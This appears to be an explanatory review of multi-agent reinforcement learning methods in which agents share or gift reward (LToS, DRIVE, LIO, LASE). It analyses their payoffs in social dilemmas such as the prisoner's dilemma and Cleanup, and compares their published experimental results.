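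The experiments compared LToS with the same low-level learner without sharing, a version with fixed sharing weights, and several other methods, including LIO. In the first experiment, two agents stand near the middle of a corridor. Each can take an uncontested goal at its own end or race for a nearer one in the middle, which only one can win. Selfish learners raced and averaged about 0.5 each, while LToS agents quickly approached the maximum of 1. At first, one agent gave the other all its reward, which removed its own reason to race.

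The second game, Jungle, has 20 agents and 12 pieces of food. An agent gets a reward of 1 for eating and 2 for attacking another agent, and the victim loses 4. In the third game, agents control traffic lights, either on a grid of 36 intersections or at 33 intersections in Shenzhen, China. The figures are averages over five training runs.

| Method | Jungle: reward per step | Grid: red lights per vehicle at each intersection | Shenzhen: red lights per vehicle at each intersection |
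|---|---|---|---|
| LToS | 0.86 | 0.58 | 1.71 |
| LToS with fixed weights | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.94 |
| Same learner, no sharing | 0.66 | 0.78 | 2.02 |
| LIO | 0.00 | 7.74 | 19.15 |
| Estimated limit | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

Fixed sharing was little better than no sharing, and on the grid it was slightly worse, so most of the benefit came from adjusting the weights. On the grid, most agents kept less of their reward during the two rush hours, and least during the heavier one. Yi and colleagues interpret this as agents cooperating more closely when traffic is heavy.

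The weights adapt to circumstances, but the objective doesn't protect an agent from a neighbour that never gives. If the neighbour's behaviour doesn't depend on the gifts, the total reward, and therefore the high-level objective, is the same whether the agent gives it nothing or everything.

Sometimes giving away more reward even raises the objective. An example is the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, with a partner that always defects and shares nothing. The pair's total is 1 if the LToS agent cooperates and 0 if it defects. As long as the agent keeps any of its reward, it does better by defecting, because cooperating would reduce what it keeps by a fraction of 0.2. If it gives everything away, both choices leave it with the same reward, so it may cooperate. The total is then higher on average, but the free-riding partner receives all of it.

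Yi and colleagues did not test a selfish or unresponsive co-player. Their design is reasonable for traffic lights, which all belong to one city and have no interests of their own.

### DRIVE: compensating whoever is worse off

The third method, DRIVE, calculates payments from the rewards the agents have just received, rather than learning them with a separate network or policy (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026, *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*). The payments are meant to keep working when the scale of the rewards changes. In MATE, an earlier method from an overlapping group of researchers, agents exchange tokens of a fixed value. In the prisoner's dilemma that Yang and colleagues use, a token must be worth at least 1 to make cooperation worthwhile. If every payoff were ten times larger, the token would have to be worth at least 10.

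DRIVE (Dynamic Reward Incentives for Variable Exchange) works as follows at each time step:

1. An agent i whose reward u_i turned out at least as well as it had predicted sends u_i to its neighbours as a request.
2. Each neighbour j replies with the difference Δ_ij = ū_j − u_i, where ū_j is j's own average reward so far in the current batch of training episodes.
3. Agent i trains on u_i − (the lowest difference it sent to others) + (the lowest difference it received).

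In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, suppose Row defects every round and Column cooperates. Row gets 1.2 and sends a request. Column, whose average is −0.2, replies with −0.2 − 1.2 = −1.4. Row then trains on 1.2 − 1.4 = −0.2 and Column on −0.2 + 1.4 = 1.2, so they have swapped payoffs. When both do the same thing, the differences are zero and nothing changes. The players therefore train on this game:

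| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 1, 1 | 1.2, −0.2 |
| Row defects | −0.2, 1.2 | 0, 0 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does. Because replies use an average, DRIVE's penalty is small for an accidental defection and grows with repeated defection. After a long run of mutual cooperation, Column's average is about 1, so a single defection gives Row about 1.2 − 0.2 = 1, the same as cooperating.

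If all rewards are multiplied by a positive number c and shifted by b, the shift cancels out of every difference and the differences are multiplied by c. The reward after the exchange is therefore also multiplied by c and shifted by b. The agents rescale their returns to a standard mean and spread before learning from them, so the change doesn't affect their learning. This holds only if c and b are the same for every agent.

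Altmann and colleagues ran each method 20 times in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Coins with two and four players, and Harvest, a 12-player apple-picking game. With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE performed about equally well and cooperated most in both versions of Coins and in Harvest, where MATE was slightly ahead. The researchers then varied the rewards during training in four ways, including a steady rise to five times the original scale and a decay to about 2% of it. DRIVE kept cooperating, apart from brief dips when one pattern brought the scale close to zero. MATE got worse in nearly every case, sometimes falling below learners that made no payments, and LIO held up only in four-player Coins. The researchers did not retune the rival methods after the rewards changed, so the results support the claim that DRIVE needs no retuning but don't show that it is generally better than MATE.

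DRIVE's weakness is that it depends on honest participation. Altmann and colleagues calculate that a defector that sends no request keeps its reward of 1.2 and leaves the cooperator with −0.2. They suggest that the defector loses the benefits of the exchange, but the exchange mostly penalises defectors. They concede that no scheme based on self-reported signals can punish an agent that both defects and stays silent. If a defector does send requests, one truthful neighbour is enough to penalise it, even in a large group.

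An ordinary selfish learner takes no part in DRIVE's exchange, so a DRIVE agent paired with one would train on its own unmodified rewards and would probably learn to defect as well. Defecting would protect the DRIVE agent from lasting exploitation, but in a game like Cleanup it would hurt the cooperators too.

Even among agents that take part, DRIVE has a second problem, because its rule compares rewards and ignores contributions. In Cleanup, a player that picks an apple would compensate an idle player as much as a cleaner, since neither has earned anything, and the idle player could accept this compensation indefinitely without changing its behaviour. DRIVE is also not budget-balanced in groups of three or more, because the apple picker gives up only the largest single amount while each poorer neighbour receives its own compensation. Altmann and colleagues analysed non-compliance only theoretically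 and did not run DRIVE in Cleanup.

### Why the results for LIO conflict

In Yang and colleagues' version of Cleanup, pairs of LIO agents collected nearly as much reward as a centrally trained pair, while ordinary actor-critic learners cleaned the river but then competed for the apples. But when Gemp and colleagues tested D3C on this game, plain actor-critic learners (A2C) also did nearly as well as possible. Because LIO needs access to the other agents' policies, Gemp and colleagues didn't run it themselves and compared their learning curves with the published LIO curves.

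The disagreement is therefore about the baseline, and differences between the two actor-critic implementations could explain it. This version of Cleanup is also restricted, because apples grow fast and players can't turn or fine each other, so the Escape Room is better evidence for LIO. LIO agents there came close to the best possible totals of 9 with two players and 8 with three, while ordinary learners ended with negative totals.

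Other researchers got much worse results from LIO. Kong and colleagues found that it struggled in all four of their grid worlds, including a harder Cleanup with four players. In Yi and colleagues' corridor game, LIO agents soon cooperated but couldn't sustain it, and in Jungle most of them stayed away from the food to avoid attacks. Yi and colleagues point out that a LIO agent has to learn how much reward to give each co-player, which is difficult when 20 agents keep moving and it can't tell them apart. *MEDIATE* (2024), a paper on a successor to MATE, cites results in which MATE beat LIO on several benchmarks.

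All these comparisons come from researchers presenting or extending a rival method, who had less reason than Yang and colleagues to tune LIO well. Tuning matters a lot because both α and the maximum payment depend on the game. But Altmann and colleagues followed the original advice and set the maximum to the largest penalty in each game, and LIO still cooperated less than DRIVE in two-player Coins, so poor tuning is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Even if it were, LIO agents would still learn only part of how generous to be, because someone else has to set the scale of their payments for each new game.

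## LASE: gifts set by how friendly a co-player seems

Kong and colleagues presented LASE (Learning to balance Altruism and Self-interest based on Empathy) in 2024 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. A LASE agent gives reward to co-players that have just done something good for it. The agent estimates how much better off it is than it expected to be, given what the co-player might have done, and a formula turns this estimate into a gift. Unlike a LIO agent, which gives reward to change what a co-player does next, a LASE agent doesn't predict what its gift will achieve.

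### From a co-player's action to a gift

LASE's gifts are budget-balanced. At each time step, agent i gives a fraction w_ij of its reward to each co-player j and keeps the rest. The weights form a mixing matrix like D3C's, except that they change from step to step. The principle "what I give is what I lose" comes from *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020), where giving was an extra action that split one unit of reward equally among all agents within range. Those agents had to learn when to give, and they couldn't single out helpful co-players because they couldn't tell one another apart. A LASE agent can tell its co-players apart and doesn't have to learn when to give.

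To work out w_ij, agent i needs a value network. This network estimates Q_i(a), the future game reward that agent i can expect from its current observation and everyone's current actions a. Agent i then replaces j's action with each of the other actions j could have taken, leaves everyone else's actions as they were, and averages the resulting estimates according to how likely it thought each action was. The average is called a counterfactual baseline. The weight is

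w_ij = (Q_i(a) − baseline) ÷ ((n − 1) × (highest Q_i − lowest Q_i))

where the highest and lowest values are taken over j's possible actions.

In an invented example, an apple picker in four-player Cleanup expects a future reward of 6 if a co-player cleans, 4 if it stands still and 3 if it competes for apples. The picker had given these actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, so the baseline is 4.7. If the co-player cleans, the picker gives it (6 − 4.7) ÷ (3 × 3), or about 14% of its reward at that step. If the co-player does anything else, the weight is negative. Kong and colleagues set negative weights to zero, so a LASE agent can withhold a gift but can't take reward from a co-player.

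The factor n − 1 stops an agent from giving away more than its reward, since no co-player can get more than 1/(n − 1) of it. A co-player gets that much only if it takes the best action for the giver when the giver was certain it would take the worst. Kong and colleagues compare this to the particular happiness people feel when someone they thought unkind helps them. So a gift depends on surprise as well as help. If the picker had been certain that the co-player would clean, the baseline would have been 6 and the gift zero.

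Dividing by the range between the highest and lowest values makes the weights independent of the scale of the rewards, so LASE doesn't need a maximum payment chosen for each game, as LIO does. But it also means the weights don't reflect how much a co-player's choice matters to the giver. If the choice between two moves changes the giver's expected return by only 0.01, the better move can earn the co-player as large a fraction of the reward as it would if the difference were 5. When a co-player's actions hardly matter, the differences between the estimates may be mostly error, and the agent then gives away reward more or less at random.

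The baseline comes from COMA, a method for training teams that share a single reward. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, used it to estimate how much an agent's own action contributed to the team's result, while Kong and colleagues use it to estimate how much another agent's action contributed to the agent's own result. In both cases, the difference from the baseline averages out to zero if the action probabilities are right, because better-than-expected actions offset worse ones. In COMA, the baseline reduces noise without changing what the agents learn on average. In LASE, the average gift is positive only because the method sets negative weights to zero.

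### Guessing what a co-player sees

The baseline requires a probability for each thing a co-player might do, but a LASE agent has no access to its co-players' policies and often can't see what they see. In Cleanup, for instance, the map is 8×8 and each agent sees only a 5×5 area. A perspective-taking module makes the guess in two steps:

1. An observation conversion network takes agent i's own observation and the identity of co-player j, and produces an imagined observation for j.
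2. A policy network turns the imagined observation into probabilities for j's actions. Agent i doesn't use this network to act. The network learns from agent i's own game rewards, before any gifts, so it roughly describes what agent i would do in j's place if nobody gave anything.

The observation conversion network is trained to reduce a weighted sum of two errors:

0.9 × (error in predicting what j actually did) + 0.1 × (difference between the imagined observation and agent i's own)

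The second error has a small weight and keeps the imagined observation consistent with map features that both agents probably see. An agent must observe its co-players' actions for this, but it doesn't need their rewards, observations or network parameters.

The idea of predicting others with a model of oneself predates LASE. Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied two-player games in which each player has a hidden goal, such as a colour of coin to collect. Their agent feeds the other player's position into its own policy network and adjusts its guess about the goal until the network's output matches what the other player did. In the coin game, these agents earned more than agents that modelled their partner in other ways, though the map was fully visible and both players had the same reward. LASE agents guess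 what the co-player sees instead of its goal, since many games have no well-defined goal.

An agent that uses its own policy to predict a co-player's actions may predict poorly when the two behave very differently. If agent i has learned never to clean, its policy network will predict cleaning only if the conversion network produces an imagined observation that leads the policy to choose cleaning. Agent i could therefore keep underestimating how likely a committed cleaner is to clean, and keep giving the cleaner gifts for behaviour it should by now expect.

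### In what sense this is empathy

Kong and colleagues use the term "cognitive empathy" for adjusting gifts to the relationship with each co-player. They cite a brain-imaging experiment by Singer, Seymour and colleagues (2006), *Empathic neural responses are modulated by the perceived fairness of others*. Thirty-two volunteers played a form of the prisoner's dilemma with two actors, one playing fairly and the other unfairly. The experimenters then scanned the volunteers' brains while the actors received painful electric shocks. Pain-related areas responded when the fair player was in pain. Their response to the unfair player's pain was significantly weaker in men, but hardly weaker in women.

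The experiment supports the general idea that people respond differently to those who have treated them well. However, it concerns a shared response to pain, which is closer to affective than to cognitive empathy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Empathy* distinguishes sharing another person's feelings from knowing or inferring their state of mind (usually called "cognitive empathy"). It also distinguishes both from sympathy, which is concern for the other person's well-being.

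By these definitions, the perspective-taking module somewhat resembles cognitive empathy, although it predicts actions rather than feelings. The gift is harder to call empathy, because its size depends on how the co-player's action affects the giver, not on how well the co-player is doing. The agents in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) do estimate how well another agent is doing. Each agent learns to predict its own reward, then applies that prediction to the other agent's situation.

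"Gratitude" might be a better word for LASE's rule. Unlike a DRIVE agent, a LASE agent has no reason to compensate a free-rider for being poor. But it also has no reason to help a struggling co-player whose actions don't affect it. And because the value network learns only from game rewards, giving gifts doesn't make a co-player seem friendlier. For instance, a cleaner would treat a generous apple picker as no friendlier than one that gives it nothing.

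### The prisoner's dilemma

With two players and two actions, the gift formula becomes very simple. Kong and colleagues assume that the networks are fully trained and replace the expected future reward with the payoff from the current round. Let q be the probability that an agent assigns to its partner cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of R = 1, S = −0.2, T = 1.2 and P = 0, an agent that cooperates gets 1 if its partner does too and −0.2 if not. When the partner cooperates, the agent is better off than it expected by

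1 − (q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−0.2)) = 1.2 × (1 − q)

The two payoffs differ by 1.2, so the gift fraction is 1 − q. The payoffs cancel in the same way if the agent defects. An agent therefore gives away 1 − q of its reward when its partner cooperates and nothing when its partner defects.

Suppose each player expects the other to cooperate with the same probability q. After the gifts, they are playing this game:

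| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 1, 1 | 1 − 1.2q, 1.2q |
| Row defects | 1.2q, 1 − 1.2q | 0, 0 |

Whatever the other player does, cooperating earns 1 − 1.2q more than defecting. When neither player expects the other to cooperate (q = 0), this advantage is 1, because a player that unexpectedly cooperates gets everything its partner earned in that round. At q = 0.5, the advantage is 0.4. At q = 1, there are no gifts, so cooperating earns 0.2 less than defecting, as in the original game.

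Two agents that predict each other accurately should therefore become more cooperative until q reaches 1/1.2, or about 0.83, and stay there. Kong and colleagues don't give this number, but it follows from their update rule. Cooperation stops rising because agents give smaller gifts to more dependable partners, and cooperating is worthwhile only because of the gifts.

At that point each agent gives away a sixth of its reward when its partner cooperates. Equal sharing with no conditions needed only a seventh in the same game. LASE needs more because an agent shares nothing with a partner that defects, so the defector avoids the small part of the agent's 0.2 loss that it would bear under unconditional sharing.

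For other payoffs, with R still 1 and P still 0, the same rule settles at a cooperation probability of

(S + T) ÷ (S + 2T − 1)

as long as T is greater than 1. This is always above one half if S is above −1, which agrees with the simulations that Kong and colleagues ran for the prisoner's dilemma and the Snowdrift game (a milder dilemma, in which a player would rather cooperate alone than have nobody cooperate). They also report full cooperation in the Stag Hunt, where T is below 1. Their rule guarantees that from an uncooperative start only if S + T is positive. If being left alone with the stag costs more than the other hunter earns by foraging, S + T is negative, and two agents that begin by almost always defecting will go on doing so.

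Two LASE agents played the same 100-round games in which A2C agents had learned to defect. Both converged to cooperating about 93% of the time. With these payoffs the pair earns 1 point for each player that cooperates, so each averaged roughly 0.93 a round out of a possible 1. Agents trained with LOLA, a method in which each agent accounts for how its partner learns, also earned a lot, but their rewards rose more slowly and less steadily.

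Kong and colleagues describe the 93% as consistent with their theory, though it is noticeably higher than 83%. Inaccurate predictions could explain the gap. The theory requires only the predicted rate to settle at 83%, so if each agent underestimates its partner by ten percentage points, gifts stay large enough to sustain a true rate of 93%. Underestimation is plausible because the prediction network learns from game rewards that favour defection. But the experiment differs from the theory in other ways, including the agents' memory of the previous round, and nobody has tested which difference matters.

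A more worrying assumption is that each agent treats its partner's prediction of its behaviour as fixed. An agent that cooperates more often becomes more predictable and so receives less for each act of cooperation, which would give a sophisticated agent a reason to remain slightly unreliable. If both agents took this into account, the same payoffs and gift formula would lead them to cooperate only about 43% of the time.

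### Four games in self-play

Kong and colleagues tested LASE in Coins, Cleanup and two four-player games they designed, both on an 8×8 map. In Sequential Stag-Hunt, an agent can catch a hare alone for a reward of 1, or hunt a stag with at least one other agent and split a reward of 10. Each agent leaves the game after its first catch. Sequential Snowdrift has six piles of snow. Clearing a pile gives every agent 6, but the agent that clears it loses 4, so it gains only 2.

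Each method was trained five times with different random seeds. The comparison included ordinary A2C learners, LIO, agents penalized for unequal rewards, and agents given extra reward for influencing what others do. It also included group-reward agents, which train on the total reward of all agents and were meant to show roughly the best possible result.

In Snowdrift, LASE agents came close to the maximum total of 120, which requires clearing all six piles. They also came close to the maximum of 20 in Stag-Hunt, where they did better than the group-reward agents. In Stag-Hunt, an agent leaves the game once it makes a catch and gets no share of what others catch later. Group-reward agents therefore learned to wait until the last few steps and often missed the chance to hunt a stag together. This result shows a problem with training on the group's total when agents can leave early, but it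 provides little evidence about gifts.

Group-reward agents beat LASE in the other three games, including Coins and Cleanup, where selfish play does the most damage. In those two games, A2C learners and influence-seeking agents barely improved on the result when everyone defects. LASE agents did much better, and matched or exceeded the inequality-averse agents, which have the advantage of seeing everyone's rewards.

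Kong and colleagues then doubled the number of agents to eight and enlarged the maps to 12×12. The total rewards were as follows.

| Method | Larger Cleanup | Larger Snowdrift |
|---|---|---|
| LASE | 56.5 | 232.6 |
| Inequality-averse agents | 20.8 | 227.8 |
| Influence-seeking agents | 3.5 | 207.5 |
| LIO | 1.3 | 20.3 |
| A2C | 0.1 | 135.0 |

LASE's result is strong in Cleanup, where its agents earned almost three times as much as those trained with the next best method. It also scored highest in Snowdrift, but that result is less impressive. If the rewards for clearing a pile are unchanged in the larger game, each pile adds 8 × 6 − 4 = 44 to the total, and clearing all 12 would bring 528. The LASE agents would then have cleared only about five piles on average, and the inequality-averse agents nearly as many. There are no figures for group-reward agents in the larger games, so it is hard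 to tell how much of the shortfall comes from the lack of cooperation and how much from the difficulty of finding 12 piles in 70 steps.

### How much the agents give

The next table lists the mean gift weights late in training. In the version without perspective-taking, the agents treat all of a co-player's possible actions as equally likely. In the last column, the agents predict its actions from what the co-player actually saw instead of having to imagine it.

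| Game | LASE | Without perspective-taking | With the co-player's real observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | 0.346 | 0.457 | 0.295 |
| Snowdrift | 0.234 | 0.354 | – |
| Coins | 0.222 | 0.343 | 0.193 |
| Stag-Hunt | 0.072 | 0.081 | 0.063 |

The reported figures can be read in two ways. According to a formula in the appendix, the 0.346 for Cleanup is a sum over all 12 combinations of giver and recipient among the four players. Each agent would then have given away only about 9% of its reward in total, and about 2% in Stag-Hunt. If the figure is instead the total that a typical agent gave, the share in Cleanup was about 35%. The 0.346 can't be an average per recipient, because no agent can give any one co-player more than a third of its reward. The Snowdrift figure is also uncertain, because an appendix table appears to give it as 0.023, ten times smaller.

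Removing perspective-taking increased the gifts in every game, by about a third in Cleanup and by half in Coins. Without it, an agent's baseline doesn't adjust to a cooperative co-player, so the agent keeps giving as long as the co-player's action is better than a random one. In the first example, the picker's baseline would stay at 4.33, and the picker would give the cleaner about 19% of its reward each time, however reliably the cleaner worked.

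The group's reward, however, fell only slightly without perspective-taking, which suggests that the module isn't essential for cooperation. In the two-player prisoner's dilemma it may even reduce cooperation, because agents that always assume q = 0.5 would give half their reward for every act of cooperation, making cooperation always the better choice. A budget-balanced gift only moves reward from giver to recipient, so smaller gifts don't save the group any reward, although Kong and colleagues present them as a saving in communication.

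Giving the agents a co-player's real observation, which improved their predictions, reduced the weights further in Cleanup, Coins and Stag-Hunt, as one would expect if agents give more for actions they didn't predict. The weights also varied less. In Coins, their standard deviation fell from 0.186, almost as large as the mean, to 0.055. Much of the moment-to-moment variation in a LASE agent's gifts in that game therefore reflects its uncertainty about what the other player sees. Kong and colleagues suggest smoothing the weights over time, but haven't tried it.

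### Paying the agent that cleans

Cleanup is the hardest of the four games for a gifting method because cleaning brings the cleaner no direct reward. Different agents take on the cleaning in different training runs, so Kong and colleagues show one run in detail. In this run, one agent did all the cleaning and earned nothing directly from the game, while the other three picked apples. The pickers all gave more to the cleaner than to one another, and the gap between the cleaner's reward and theirs narrowed.

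A gift is a fraction of the reward the giver earns at that step, so the cleaner gets nothing for its work until another agent picks an apple. The cleaner then receives a gift if the picker's value network rates the cleaner's current action as better than expected. Its gifts therefore depend on a clean river, which produces more apples and so more reward for the others to share, but no gift is tied to the particular act of cleaning that let an apple grow.

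To measure how evenly the reward ended up, Kong and colleagues used a formula that also appears in Lupu and Precup:

equality = 1 − (sum of |R_i − R_j| over all i and j) ÷ (2n × total reward)

Here R_i is agent i's return, and a score of 1 means everyone earned the same. In Cleanup, LASE scored 0.802 and the group-reward agents scored 0.496. Two of the four group-reward agents collected all the apples, and an even split between those two would give a score of 0.5.

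A score of 0.802 can leave the cleaner with far less than the pickers. If three pickers earn the same and the cleaner gets nothing, the score is 0.75. It rises to 0.802 if the cleaner gets about a sixth of what each picker keeps, which requires each picker to give up about 5% of their apples. This fits the lower reading of the gift weights, in which agents gave away about 9% in total, better than the higher one. The calculation is rough, because the pickers may not have earned equal amounts and the score may combine runs with different divisions of labour.

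Such small gifts might still be enough to keep the only cleaner working. If it stops, the apples soon run out, so it has to compare the gifts with what it could pick before then. It would have a much stronger reason to stop if another agent were ready to take over the cleaning.

Without perspective-taking, equality in Cleanup fell to 0.685, even though the agents gave more. The extra gifts probably went to the wrong recipients, such as other pickers whose moves happened to be better than random ones. This is the best evidence that perspective-taking is useful, because it suggests the predictions help direct reward to the agent doing the cleaning.

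Equality scores have to be read alongside total reward. In Cleanup, A2C learners scored 0.824 for equality and influence-seeking agents 0.892, both higher than LASE, but they collected almost no apples. Inequality-averse agents, which penalise unequal outcomes directly, scored 0.708 and also earned less than LASE agents.

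## How LASE treats free-riders and reliable cooperators

Kong and colleagues also tested LASE outside self-play in two four-player Cleanup experiments, each with one LASE agent and three co-players of a different kind.

### A cleaner, an apple collector and a random agent

In the first experiment, the three co-players followed fixed scripts. One always cleaned the river, one always tried to collect apples, and one acted at random. The LASE agent gave the largest fraction of its reward to the cleaner, less to the random agent, and least to the apple collector. Kong and colleagues plot averages over five training runs and say the cleaner received significantly more than the other two agents, but they don't mention a statistical test.

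This experiment is the most direct evidence that LASE gives selectively. The apple collector neither cleaned nor shared reward with anyone who did, and it received the smallest gifts. This shows that a LASE agent can tell a cleaner from a free-rider. But because the scripts never changed, it doesn't show that the agent would cut its gifts to a partner that stopped cleaning. The paper also doesn't report this group's rewards or whether the LASE agent did any cleaning itself.

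### One LASE agent among three selfish learners

In the second experiment, Kong and colleagues trained a LASE agent for 30,000 episodes with three A2C learners, which can change their behaviour but never give gifts. For comparison, they trained a group-reward agent in the same way.

| Group | Who cleans | What the first agent earns | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four A2C learners | Hardly anyone | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
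| One group-reward agent and three A2C learners | The group-reward agent | Nothing | High |
| One LASE agent and three A2C learners | One of the A2C learners | Its apples, minus its gifts | About as high |

The gifts probably caused the difference. Without them, a LASE agent would train on its own game reward, as A2C does, so the group of four A2C learners shows roughly what would have happened without gifts.

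Both mixed groups ended up with one cleaner and three pickers, which would explain why their totals were similar. LASE mainly changed which agent cleaned, since the LASE agent picked apples and rewarded a selfish learner for cleaning.

Suppose the three pickers collected equal numbers of apples and the cleaner collected none. The cleaner then ended with at most a third of what each selfish picker earned, because the selfish pickers gave nothing and the LASE agent could give the cleaner at most a third of its reward. The cleaner probably got much less, since a LASE agent gives the full third only for a complete surprise. The selfish pickers kept all their apples and did better than both the cleaner and the LASE agent.

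Whether those two pickers were free-riders depends on the definition. *OpenSocialJax* (2026), a benchmark with its own version of Cleanup, uses the team's total cleaning to distinguish free-riding from specialisation. If fewer agents clean but the total stays high, the agents have probably specialised, as groups of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B did. If total cleaning and returns both fall, they are probably free-riding. By this measure the LASE group had a healthy division of labour. But the measure covers the whole team, so it doesn't show whether a particular picker pays the cleaner. Unlike the pickers in self-play, the two selfish pickers neither cleaned nor paid.

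Withdrawing gifts from agents that left the cleaning to others would have made little difference, as with the free-rider in the public goods game. They relied on apples that grew because someone else was cleaning, and a LASE agent can't stop anyone from picking apples. The scripted apple collector likewise kept every apple it picked.

Groups of people have solved this problem by taking turns instead. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, had groups of five people play Cleanup. The groups succeeded when players could identify each other and track reputations, but failed when players were anonymous. A player can't clean and eat at the same time, so a player who takes a turn cleaning the river gives up some of what a free-rider would keep.

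The evidence from the second experiment is thin. Kong and colleagues list the plots that show the spread across five runs, and none is from this experiment. Because the division of labour changes from run to run, the results for individual agents may come from a single run. They also don't report how much the LASE agent gave to each of the three learners.

### Smaller gifts for dependable partners

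A LASE agent's gifts depend on surprise, so they should shrink as it learns to predict a cooperative partner. In the earlier invented example, an apple picker thought there was a 0.5 chance that its co-player would clean, and it gave away 14% of its reward when the co-player did. If it had put the chance at 0.9 and split the remaining probability evenly, the gift would have been just under 3%. At 0.99, it would have been 0.3%.

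The next table extends the example to three co-players like those in the first experiment. In the middle column, the picker uses its original guess for all three (0.5 for cleaning, 0.2 for standing still and 0.3 for competing). In the last column, it gives each of the random agent's actions its true probability of one third, and for each of the other two agents it gives 0.9 to the action that agent always takes.

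| Co-player | Average gift with the same guess about everyone | Average gift with good predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Always cleans | 14% | 3% |
| Acts at random | 5% | 6% |
| Always competes for apples | 0% | 0% |

When the predictions are good, the picker gives the most to the random agent, which gets a gift whenever it happens to clean and loses nothing when it doesn't.

The cleaner received more than the random agent, as in the middle column, which suggests that the LASE agent did not predict the cleaner very well. Prediction was hard because the LASE agent saw only part of the map and had to choose among seven possible actions. Even a committed cleaner moves in different directions depending on where the waste is. An apple picker that uses its own policy to predict others may also underestimate how often they clean.

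Some of the LASE agent's gifts to the cleaner may therefore have resulted from poor predictions. The self-play results in Cleanup also suggest this, because the gift weights fell by about 15% when the agents could use a co-player's real observation. The weights were still far from zero, so gifts may never disappear entirely in a game this complicated.

A similar problem arises in economics with production targets. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) studies an enterprise whose current performance helps to set its future targets. Doing well brings a higher reward now but a more ambitious target later, so the enterprise has to weigh the two. In LASE, the counterfactual baseline corresponds to the target, and a co-player raises it by being dependable.

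When a LASE agent is almost certain that its partner will cooperate, it gives the partner almost nothing, so the partner loses little in gifts by defecting. A partner that the agent doesn't trust can gain more by cooperating than a trusted partner can lose by defecting.

### A partner that gives nothing back

Kong and colleagues analyse the two-player game only for a pair of LASE agents. The case of a partner that gives no gifts is this reference's inference from their equations, under the same simplifying assumptions.

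Take the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 1.2, 1, 0 and −0.2, and let q be the probability that the partner cooperates. The LASE agent predicts q correctly. It gives away a fraction 1 − q of its reward when the partner cooperates, and nothing otherwise, so it keeps the following:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| LASE agent cooperates | q | −0.2 |
| LASE agent defects | 1.2q | 0 |

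The agent gives away the same fraction whether it cooperated or defected. Its own gifts therefore reduce both payoffs in the first column but leave defection ahead. On average, the gain from cooperating instead of defecting is

q × (q − 1.2q) + (1 − q) × (−0.2 − 0) = −0.2q² − 0.2(1 − q)

This is negative for every q, ranging from −0.2 to −0.15. With other payoffs it becomes q²(R − T) + (1 − q)(S − P), which is also negative because R < T and S < P in any prisoner's dilemma. A LASE agent should therefore learn to defect against any partner that gives no gifts. If the partner always cooperates, q approaches 1 and the LASE agent's gifts disappear too. It then earns 1.2 a round while its partner loses 0.2, the same as if the partner had met a selfish learner.

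Gifts still affect what a selfish partner does. Once the LASE agent defects every round, a partner that cooperates gets −0.2 from the game and 1.2 × (1 − q) as a gift, or 1 − 1.2q in total, while a partner that defects gets 0. A selfish learner that takes the size of the gifts as given should therefore cooperate more and more often until q reaches 0.83, where cooperating also gives it 0. The table shows where each pairing should settle.

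| Partner | How often the partner cooperates | How often the LASE agent cooperates | Partner's average reward | LASE agent's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another LASE agent | 83% | 83% | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Always cooperates | 100% | 0% | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always defects | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Selfish learner | 83% | 0% | 0 | 0.83 |
| Selfish partner that takes account of how its behaviour changes the gifts | 42% | 0% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

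The prediction for a selfish learner resembles the second Cleanup experiment, where a selfish learner did the work in return for gifts and the LASE agent did none. The LIO agent that defected while rewarding an ordinary learner for cooperating behaved similarly. In these equations, LASE's self-interested policy protects it from defectors, and would do so even if it never gave a gift.

The prediction for an unconditional cooperator is harder to reconcile with the first experiment, in which the scripted cleaner did receive gifts. Imperfect predictions by the agent can explain the gifts, but in the equations they would not lead it to cooperate. If the agent underestimates how likely such a partner is to cooperate, it gives more away, but it still keeps more by defecting unless it gives everything away. The paper doesn't report whether the LASE agent helped the scripted cleaner with the river,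 which would be the obvious check.

The inference may also be too harsh for Cleanup, where a LASE agent that only picks apples can still be useful if it gives the cleaner some of its reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each defection reduces the partner's reward by 1.2. Coins with a scripted partner that never steals and never gives would be a better test for the problem, but Kong and colleagues used Coins only for self-play. The equations also leave out retaliation. A tit-for-tat partner would punish defection in later rounds, and a LASE agent that learned this might cooperate without any gifts.

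### Gaming the friendliness estimate

The last row of the table describes a partner that deliberately stays unreliable. If it cooperates a fraction q of the time, its average reward is q × (1 − 1.2q), which is highest when q is about 0.42.

The partner has to be hard to predict for this to work. If it alternated, a LASE agent that could see the previous move would soon expect each cooperative round and give nothing for it. But because LASE updates its prediction networks only once every 20 episodes in these experiments, a partner could also defect long enough to lower the agent's expectations, then cooperate and collect large gifts until the predictions adjusted.

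Computer security researchers call a related trick an on-off attack. *Trustworthy mobile edge caching* (2026) describes a network node that behaves honestly to build trust and then uses that trust to do harm. The paper's defence is a correction that stops trust from rising quickly after a few good interactions. LASE tends to do the opposite, giving the largest gift for the first good action after a long run of bad ones. An attacker would therefore gain during the honest phase rather than the dishonest one.

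Learning agents can find such patterns without help. In *The AI Economist* (2020), simulated workers who paid taxes in ten periods per episode learned to alternate between high and low incomes, which lowered their average tax rate. An A2C learner would find it harder to manipulate LASE's predictions, because those predictions change between batches of episodes and A2C learns from rewards within an episode. A learner that models how its partner learns, as LOLA does, would be better able to manipulate them.

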